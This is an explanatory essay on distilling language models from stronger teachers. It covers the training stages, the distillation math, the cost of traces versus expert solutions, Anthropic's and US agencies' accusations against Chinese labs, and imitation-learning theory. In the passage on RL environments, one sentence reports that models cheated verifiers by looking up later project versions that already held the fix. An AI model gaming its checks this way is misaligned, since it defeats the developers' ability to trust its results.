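# Distillation from stronger AI models as a substitute for human data: what it does for followers and for the frontier

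## Human training data and how distillation replaces it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Distillation means training one such model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually the stronger of the two and may belong to a competitor. Distillation can save developers money. Turning a raw model into a useful one takes worked solutions, grading criteria, judgments of which of two answers is better, and problems that come with a way of checking the answer. Developers would otherwise pay people to make this material, but a strong model can produce some of it for little more than the price of running it.

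### Where people come into training

Developers train current models in stages, with people providing demonstrations, judgments, and tasks with verifiers, and deciding what the training should aim for.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and its parameters (its internal numbers) shift slightly each time toward a better prediction. People wrote that text, but the developer did not pay them to, so "human data" normally excludes it. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following someone's instructions. Their paper describes how OpenAI turned its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT,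 and later recipes follow the same outline.

OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to requests. Some requests came from customers, and the contractors wrote others. Each answer is a demonstration, an example of a task done well. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model to predict the next token, but only on the demonstrations. About 13,000 prompts were enough for this stage, a tiny amount compared with the text a model sees in pretraining.

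The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. To get scores for InstructGPT, OpenAI had contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, across roughly 33,000 prompts. It then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and used it to score new answers to 31,000 unlabelled prompts. After this training, the contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

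A reward model estimates what people would prefer. For some tasks, a developer can instead use a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, test suite or automated grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a model this way. The model had to give its final answers to mathematics questions in a fixed format, so that a simple rule could compare them with the known solutions, and its code had to pass prepared test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training weighted each one by its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the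 question.

Training on mathematics needs only a question and an answer, but most other work also needs a setting in which the model can act. Developers call the combination of a task, a setting, and a verifier that scores the result an environment. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers about environments. In one typical environment, the model gets a frozen software project with failing tests and has to fix the bug so that they pass. In another, it has to build a pivot table from raw figures in a working imitation of Excel, and a grader compares the result with a reference. Somebody has to build the environment, write the prompt, and make sure the verifier doesn't reward cheating. One interviewee mentioned models looking up later versions of the project, which already contained the fix. Somebody also has to set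 the difficulty, for the reason the 16 attempts show, and several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. Interviewees usually quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task.

The choice of what to train for is harder to price, and easy to overlook because nobody delivers it as a dataset. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader idea of human values. DeepSeek's model mixed languages in its working, and its developers added a reward for sticking to one because people find the result easier to read, even though this slightly lowered performance. That decision could not have come from a verifier, and neither could the decision about which skills to train. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected training on office workflows to grow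 quickly because they are both valuable and easy to score.

### Two meanings of distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term "distillation" to machine learning. The student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities, including those the teacher gives to wrong answers. For example, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. From this difference, the student can learn that a BMW resembles a garbage truck more than a carrot, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

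The trouble is that a good teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are tiny, so they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the probabilities first. If $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score for option $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher $T$ spreads them more evenly. The student's probabilities $q_i^{(T)}$ come from its own scores in the same way. Training then lowers the loss

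$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log \frac{p_i^{(T)}}{q_i^{(T)}} \; - \; \lambda \log q_y^{(1)}$$

The first term is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. (Hinton and colleagues wrote it as a cross-entropy, which differs only by an amount the student cannot change.) The second term rewards the student for the correct answer $y$, when it is known. Hinton and colleagues got the best results when its weight $\lambda$ was considerably smaller than the first term's. The factor $T^2$ offsets the shrinking of the first term's gradient, which scales as $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. For a language model, the developer sums the first term over every token position in the text.

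For example, after "The photo shows a", a teacher might score the possible next tokens *car*, *truck* and *carrot* at 6, 2 and −2, while the student scores them at 4, 0 and 0. Both models score *car* highest, but the student has not yet learned that *truck* is more likely than *carrot*.

| Next token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 4 | Student, T = 4 | Training on the word "car" alone | Training on the teacher's T = 4 probabilities |
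|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 98.2% | 66.5% | 57.6% | pushes up | pushes up |
| truck | 1.8% | 24.5% | 21.2% | pushes down | pushes up |
| carrot | 0.03% | 9.0% | 21.2% | pushes down | pushes down |

The sum in the first term comes to 0.054 here, or 0.86 after multiplying by 16. The word alone pushes *truck* and *carrot* down by the same amount, and only the teacher's probabilities separate them. Training on those probabilities can greatly reduce errors. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network that Hinton and colleagues trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test images, and a bigger network made 67. The small network made 74 when it also had to match the bigger one's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the transfer data, and after they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

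All of this requires the teacher's probabilities, but a company that sells access to its model through an interface normally returns only text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation under this limit, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples of such teachers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), shows how the limit changes the formula. A single sampled token replaces the teacher's probabilities, with that token counted as 100 percent and every other token as zero. The first term becomes the ordinary next-token loss, and distillation becomes supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by a model.

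In the example, the student would receive *car*, the same as from a human label. If the developer asked a thousand times, *truck* would come back about 18 times, so the developer could estimate the probabilities from the text, but only slowly. A long answer has hundreds or thousands of positions, and the student usually sees one token at each. The standard form of on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores each token, also needs the teacher's probabilities.

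This second meaning is now the common one. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, suggests that "synthetic data" (training data written by a model) would be a better name for it. It is also the older practice. According to *KDFP* (2026), teacher models already generated training data for students in the 2006 paper that introduced the technique, nine years before Hinton and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's probabilities.

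### From instructions to reasoning traces

The practice caught on among language models through *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which used no outside teacher. The researchers wrote 175 tasks by hand and had GPT-3 continue the list. In each round, they showed the model eight tasks, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and asked for more. A filter removed new instructions that were too similar to old ones. This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked instances. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found 54 percent valid in every respect. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of the comparable InstructGPT model, which was trained with human annotations and private user data.

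In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford had a stronger model write the training data. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, and the group used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta for less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. Five student authors judged the answers, which were to single requests such as writing an email, so the result is weak evidence about harder work. The Stanford group also reported that Alpaca made up facts more readily than text-davinci-003. They prohibited commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms banned using its output to develop competing models. Most commercial providers have a similar rule, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

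In 2025, interest in distillation shifted to reasoning traces, the long step-by-step working that models trained against verifiers write before the final answer. DeepSeek released R1 that January under a licence that lets anyone distil from it, along with six smaller models it had distilled from R1. A trace gives the student much more to learn from than an answer does, because the solution to a competition problem may be a single number, while the working can run to thousands of tokens, each of which the student learns to predict. Several developers hide their models' reasoning tokens, and Lambert, writing as natolambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks a teacher's data would be very hard to train on without them.

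### What a teacher can supply

Demonstrations are the easy case, as Alpaca's bill makes clear. A teacher can write them in bulk, with or without the working.

Judgments are nearly as easy to get from a model, and developers call them AI feedback. To train the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs whose average verdict was clear. Another company's model can also supply judgments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a statement quoted by Interconnects that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against written criteria.

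Distillation only partly replaces human-made tasks and verifiers. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a recipe in which one model invents a user's request ("What will the weather be in Leiden this weekend, and do I need an umbrella?") together with the tools and the correct answer, a second model attempts it, and a third checks that the tool calls and the reply fit. The developer trains only on attempts that pass. This works where correctness is easy to check. They warn that open-ended work may have no trusted reference to check against, which leaves the verifier with only another model's opinion. A follower who buys text from a stronger model also does not get the environments that model was trained in. Lambert says that prompts are now often the hardest part to get, especially ones with carefully designed environments.

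A student model takes on the choices its teacher's developers made about how a model should behave, good or bad. Alpaca's answers were short because text-davinci-003's were, and nobody at Stanford had to decide on their length. The student's developers can also choose their own aims and use the teacher to carry them out. But copying a teacher doesn't help with a decision that no earlier developer has made.

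For followers, the developers whose best models are behind the strongest in the world, the question is how much paid human work they can skip by copying. For the frontier developer, which has no stronger model to copy, the question is whether it can also get by without new human input. Anthropic holds that distillation keeps followers close because it lets them acquire another lab's capabilities for a fraction of the time and money it took to develop them. Lambert thinks it gives them a start but leaves them a long stretch of reinforcement learning to do themselves. The optimistic case for the frontier rests on results like those of DeepSeek, which claims in its paper that reinforcement learning removes the need for reasoning traces labelled by people. The opposing case is that the frontier still depends on new human input because people have to build the tasks and environments. Barber and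 Denain's interviewees describe doing that at scale, without losing quality, as the main bottleneck.

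## The case that distillation is what keeps followers close

Anthropic's claim would explain how Chinese developers keep releasing models that come close to the American ones with much less computing power. According to a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025, cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 percent. Training a frontier model takes a lot of that capacity. A follower may lack the chips to repeat the teacher's training, but it can buy text the teacher generates.

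Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) applies this argument to China. Anthropic believes that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. Many observers had instead credited Chinese engineers with innovating around American limits on chip sales, and took this as a sign that the limits had failed. Anthropic argues that the limits still matter because distilling at scale also takes advanced chips. The Just Security essay concludes from the same facts that distillation undercuts the limits, because a follower that can buy the results of American computing needs less of its own.

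Distillation would also explain why followers stay close instead of catching up once and then falling back. Each new frontier model is a better teacher, and it is on sale from the day of its release. Anthropic saw the Chinese developer MiniMax collecting Claude's output for a model MiniMax had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The leader's spending on each generation therefore improves the followers' training data too. In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic called the result "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

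US officials make this case more strongly than the companies do. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said it gave them much shorter development times and lower costs. An unnamed US official went further, telling Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times in November 2026).

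### What a million traces would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a follower wants a million reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, and the teacher's output costs $20 per million tokens. Those 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000. If an expert earns $100 an hour and takes two hours to write one solution, the same money would buy 1,000 solutions.

| | Teacher's trace | Expert's solution |
|---|---|---|
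| Price of one | $0.20 | $200 |
| Number for $200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 | $2,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of a million | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Time to produce a million | about 8 hours at Alibaba's peak rate | 2 million working hours |

The last row uses a figure from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The report puts peak traffic from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, at nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day. At that rate, if each exchange yielded one trace, Alibaba would have collected a million traces in about eight hours, while the experts would need around a thousand years of combined full-time work to produce the same number.

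Distillation is still far cheaper if the follower throws away nine traces in ten because they are wrong or badly written. Each usable trace then costs $2, a hundredth of the expert's price, so the expert is the better buy only if one human solution teaches the student as much as a hundred filtered traces. That could happen on a problem the teacher cannot solve, where its traces are worth little. But a follower, by definition, is behind on many problems that a stronger model already solves.

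The example makes distillation look better than it is in some ways, though. Followers mostly can't buy the 10,000-token trace, because the leading American developers hide their models' reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, so a follower who pays the list price gets only the answer and that summary. The follower can settle for that, learn from a weaker teacher model that shows its reasoning, or break the provider's rules to get the full trace.

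Buying even the visible answers for this purpose usually breaks the rules as well, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese follower therefore has to pay for intermediaries and replace the accounts it loses, on top of the price per token. It also risks sanctions, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened in July 2026.

The example also compares a million traces with a million expert solutions, but no follower would commission that many solutions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised stage on about 13,000 prompts. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose project The Straits Times describes, reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. At the example's prices, 5,000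 expert solutions would have cost $1 million and 5,000 traces $1,000. For a university group, that difference decides whether the project happens. A large developer could pay $2 million for 10,000 expert solutions, about 2 percent of the more than $100 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4, according to Music Business Worldwide.

So the saving on experts' wages can't support the whole cost argument, and Anthropic and the agencies don't rely on it. In its June letter, Anthropic complained that rivals avoid the training and research costs of American frontier models. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports the agencies' claim that distillation reduces the need for computing power, electricity and foundational research. A good trace is the product of a long run of reinforcement learning and of the failed experiments that taught the developer how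 to set up the run. A student that learns to reproduce the trace gets part of that result through supervised fine-tuning, which is far cheaper. Only experiments, not price comparisons, can show how large that part is.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is disputed for the same reason. DeepSeek gave it as the training cost of V3, the model it later turned into R1, and many people took it as proof of a much cheaper way to build AI. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, suggests that DeepSeek may have sped up its training by using more advanced Western models. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired by distillation, but they don't estimate that cost. At $20 per million tokens, $5.6 million would buy 280 billion tokens, while the agencies speak of "billions" for all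 six companies together since late 2024. If DeepSeek paid anything near that price, it probably spent little on tokens compared with the $5.6 million. The missing cost would then be mostly the real cost to American developers of building the teacher models, which DeepSeek never had to pay.

### What the American developers allege

OpenAI was the first to complain. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an inquiry into how DeepSeek had obtained its data. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a memo to the US House of Representatives Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American capabilities while training R1's successor, according to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times (2026).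 OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions, and that the practice had grown more sophisticated despite its enforcement. Bloomberg's account includes no count of queries or estimate of what DeepSeek gained.

Eleven days later, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report lists seven developers and gives counts for five.

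| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
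| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused, no count | |
| SenseTime | not accused | accused, no count | |

The five September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. They cover very different periods, so the order of the rows can mislead. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges took place within two weeks. That is about 860,000 a day, more than five times the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its February report. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day if its traffic ran through all three months.

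The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. Even if the September figure includes the entire June count, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with an average of 640,000 a day in the earlier campaign. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

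Anthropic made these counts itself and has an interest in them, since the June letter asked Congress to penalise the laboratories and close gaps in the chip restrictions. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, which rest on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own platforms. The agencies' advisory gives the claims some support. In it, the agencies accuse five of the same seven developers and a sixth, StepFun, though they may be drawing partly on the companies' records.

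The advisory has problems of its own. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions released under the same names. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out before R1 and could have helped train the original. Mahmood, a witness at a hearing of the House committee in April 2026, described the original R1 as the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack. The agencies also said that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to train its Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month mentions only one distillation case involving models of that class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. Moonshot may have got the data by a route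 that Anthropic did not count, such as a reseller, but neither document shows whether it did.

The purposes of the exchanges, as Anthropic describes them, may matter more than the totals. Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into material for supervised fine-tuning, which Anthropic says went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the followers also gave Claude work that they would otherwise have paid people to do. Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and judge the output of other models. Xiaomi had it reconstruct programmers' working environments from records of its own users' sessions, and Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. Copied text replaces this part of human data least well. If Anthropic's account is right, followers have begun to use the teacher model to build tasks and environments as well as to write demonstrations, which makes the case for distillation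 considerably stronger than the price of traces suggests.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of distillation because labs used them for different purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and sent back its replies, and Moonshot saved at least some of this traffic for training. Most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up data that Zhipu already had.

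### What the Chinese documents record

The evidence so far comes from the accusers, but Reuters also found evidence in Chinese sources. For its November 2026 report, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies building software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the training material. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o produce training material in languages other than Chinese, which they improved and graded, then used to train small versions of Qwen. A team from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a similar method in February 2026. GPT-4o wrote plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem,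 and the team trained a smaller model to do the planning. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which Military Times carried in July as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), found that researchers linked to the Chinese military were also using distillation.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the American model answers a difficult question once, and the team can then train on that answer as often as it likes. An expert's solution can be reused in the same way, so the advantage is that the model's answer costs less to obtain.

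These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, because the researchers described it themselves and had no reason to exaggerate it. They are weaker evidence about the gap between the best followers and the frontier, because most of the examples concern small or specialised models, and GPT-4o was far from the strongest teacher available by February 2026. Reuters noted that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. It also found that the Chinese government's documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

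Chinese companies and officials dispute American accusations over distillation. In July 2026 Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation, and credited its own innovations. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation at meetings in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese government has accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and said that American companies do similar things. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng calling the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months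 later.

Most of these replies concern whether distillation is legitimate. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations directly addressed whether it is what keeps followers close, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers instead warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

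### From queries to improvement

Even if Anthropic's counts are exactly right, knowing that there were 151 million exchanges is not enough to tell how much distillation helped Qwen. One would also need to know how many of the answers Alibaba kept, which models it trained on them, and how those models scored. Finally, one would need to know how well the same models would have done on whatever Alibaba would have used instead, whether that was expert solutions, its own reinforcement learning or the output of an openly released model. Alibaba knows the first three, but possibly nobody knows the last, because a company in a hurry has little reason to train a second large model just to find out.

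Exchange counts can't replace these numbers. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had made more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but Anthropic didn't suggest that MiniMax had gained 80 times as much.

The trouble the followers took is better evidence, since companies don't keep replacing banned accounts and risking sanctions to get data they think is worthless. But the low cost of the data weakens this inference. At 20 cents a trace, a follower will sensibly buy a million traces for a small improvement, so the quantity bought is weak evidence of the data's value. Nathan Lambert and other sceptics also argue that the reported quantities are small for training a large model.

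Anthropic said in its September report that, in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The gains also spread beyond the subjects the student had copied, so a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges had little to do with either. If that holds generally, a follower doesn't have to collect examples of everything it wants its model to do. But Anthropic didn't publish the size of the student, the number of exchanges or the scores, perhaps because they would tell a distiller how much to collect. Without them, the gains could be equivalent to anything from a few weeks to a year of a follower's development time.

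In an April 2026 memo, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that foreign developers could not replicate the full capabilities of American AI through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). According to ASIS International, a security industry association, he said they could release models that seem to match the American ones on certain benchmarks at far lower cost. Such models would be a serious commercial threat. Distillation may also narrow the measured gap by more than the real one, because a student model trained on its teacher's answers to benchmark-like questions will look closest to its teacher on those questions.

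Supporting the unnamed official's claim that distillation is the "main reason" would require comparing its effect with that of everything else Chinese developers do well, and the Reuters report gives no figures for such a comparison. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, discussed the alternatives in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation and that it clearly gave Chinese developers a boost, but she thought it unlikely to be the primary factor. She considered several others at least as important, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers and the theft of secrets by other means. She added that public information doesn't make clear how large a role distillation plays. The Just Security essay,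 which argues for sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, concedes that the gain from any particular campaign is difficult to measure from outside.

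## The case that distillation gives followers only a start

Nathan Lambert reached a conclusion close to Toner's by looking at how developers train models. He wrote in Interconnects, on the day of Anthropic's first accusations, that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese labs achieve after pretraining. In August 2026, the analyst Ben Thompson claimed that distillation was now happening during reinforcement learning. Lambert, posting as natolambert, replied that a teacher's outputs matter mainly in midtraining, a stage of extra training on chosen material, and in the supervised fine-tuning that follows. He said the outputs get the student to start reasoning in steps, but the developer then has to generate more data, filter it, and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning.

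In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. A follower can buy Claude's attempts, but these are off-policy (written by another model), so training on them is more copying. The follower's own model has to write the attempts, which takes most of the computing power used in reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time because developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning.

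A strong model could still grade the follower's attempts. Lambert thinks this helps little because graders are messy during reinforcement learning, and he thinks nobody can afford to use the strongest models that way. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to influence Kimi K3, but a month later the US agencies said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's data.

Interconnected, a newsletter unrelated to Lambert's, adds an economic explanation. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese labs and concluded that they distil because China has no full data industry. American labs buy data from vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to produce it. One Chinese team tried local vendors and found the quality poor. The author argues that losing access to Claude would be a "temporary setback" for a follower, because a data industry is easy to start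 once somebody wants to pay for it.

By September, Alibaba had the highest count in Anthropic's report, and Xiaomi was also listed. This is evidence against the newsletter author's prediction that large technology companies would need distillation much less than independent labs because they have data from their own users. But distilled data is so cheap that even a company with plenty of its own data might buy it.

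### Why copying can fail on long tasks

A student model trained on demonstrations is trained only on situations its teacher got into. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played in positions a novice rarely reaches.

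Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated a bound on this damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the student departs from the teacher's choice with probability $e$ per step in the situations the teacher reaches. The student's total loss can then exceed the teacher's by as much as $eT^2$, because the student has a chance $e$ of slipping at each of the $T$ steps, and one slip can spoil up to $T$ later steps.

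The bound improves if the student trains in the situations it reaches itself, with the teacher supplying the right move. If $e$ is the error rate in those situations, the extra loss is at most $uTe$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. For $T=100$ and $e=0.001$, the extra loss can be as high as 10 with copying, but is at most 0.1 with correction if $u=1$.

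The improvement depends on $u$ being small, so the teacher must be able to recover from the student's mistakes. A teacher can usually correct an algebra mistake in a solution, but if an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, even a perfect teacher may fail the rest of the task. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound goes back to 10.

A simple task shows how the errors build up. Suppose the student has to write A, B, A, B and so on, and has learned from perfect examples to write the opposite of the previous letter. One slip then puts every later letter in the wrong place until another slip happens to put it right. Ross and colleagues cite a formula from Kääriäinen that gives the expected number of mistakes in a case like this:

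$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

If a teacher corrected the student after a mistake, it would write the letter that belongs in that position, so the student would learn to keep count.

| Steps | Copying, upper bound | Copying, the A–B task | Corrected student, upper bound with u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 284 | 1 |

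All rows use an error rate of 0.001. In the last row, the upper bound for copying is useless, because a student that got every step wrong would also make 1,000 mistakes.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger to collect these corrections. The developer lets the student act, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what it would do in each, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats.

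These are worst cases, though. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the student's shortfall relative to the teacher can grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, even without corrections. The result requires that the student use the same parameters at every step, train with the logarithmic loss, and be able to represent the teacher exactly. Language models meet the first two conditions, since ordinary next-token training uses that loss. But they choose tokens at random, and for random teachers the result also requires a condition similar to a small $u$ to avoid quadratic growth. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the student fell no further behind the teacher as the task got longer. The results for generating text were broadly similar but less clean.

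A follower can't count on the third condition, because its student is often smaller than the teacher. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), when the student cannot represent the teacher, the error from next-token training can grow with the length of the sequence, and no efficient method is likely to do much better in the worst case. So the theory supports Lambert most strongly for long tasks and for students much weaker than their teachers. Experiments are needed to measure how much copying loses in practice.

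### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads it. At each token, the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each possible next token, given everything the student had written so far. With $q$ for the student's probabilities and $p$ for the teacher's, as before, the loss is

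$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_v q_t(v)\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the student's attempt, $|y|$ is its length, $t$ runs over its tokens and $v$ over the possible tokens at each point. Hinton and colleagues weighted the comparison by the teacher's probabilities, whereas this loss weights it by the student's. It therefore penalises the student heavily for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, and only lightly for leaving out some of what the teacher might have written.

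In practice the developer can use only the token the student wrote, and give it the weight $\log p_t(y_t) - \log q_t(y_t)$. In the earlier example, "The photo shows a", the student gives *carrot* a probability of 1.8 percent and the teacher gives it 0.03 percent, so if the student writes *carrot*, it gets a weight of about −4. *Car* and *truck* get about +0.02, because the two models nearly agree on them.

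Reinforcement learning with a verifier gives every token of a failed attempt the same negative weight, even the tokens that were fine. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model was asked how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan and got it wrong by treating the question as arithmetic. The teacher model penalized the tokens where the small model went wrong, but not the final answer, which followed from the mistake.

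This extra detail saves a lot of computing. Thinking Machines quotes results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose student model scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, after training on demonstrations. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Adding on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4 and took 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines brought a student from 60 to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts, and estimated that plain copying would have taken about 2 million.

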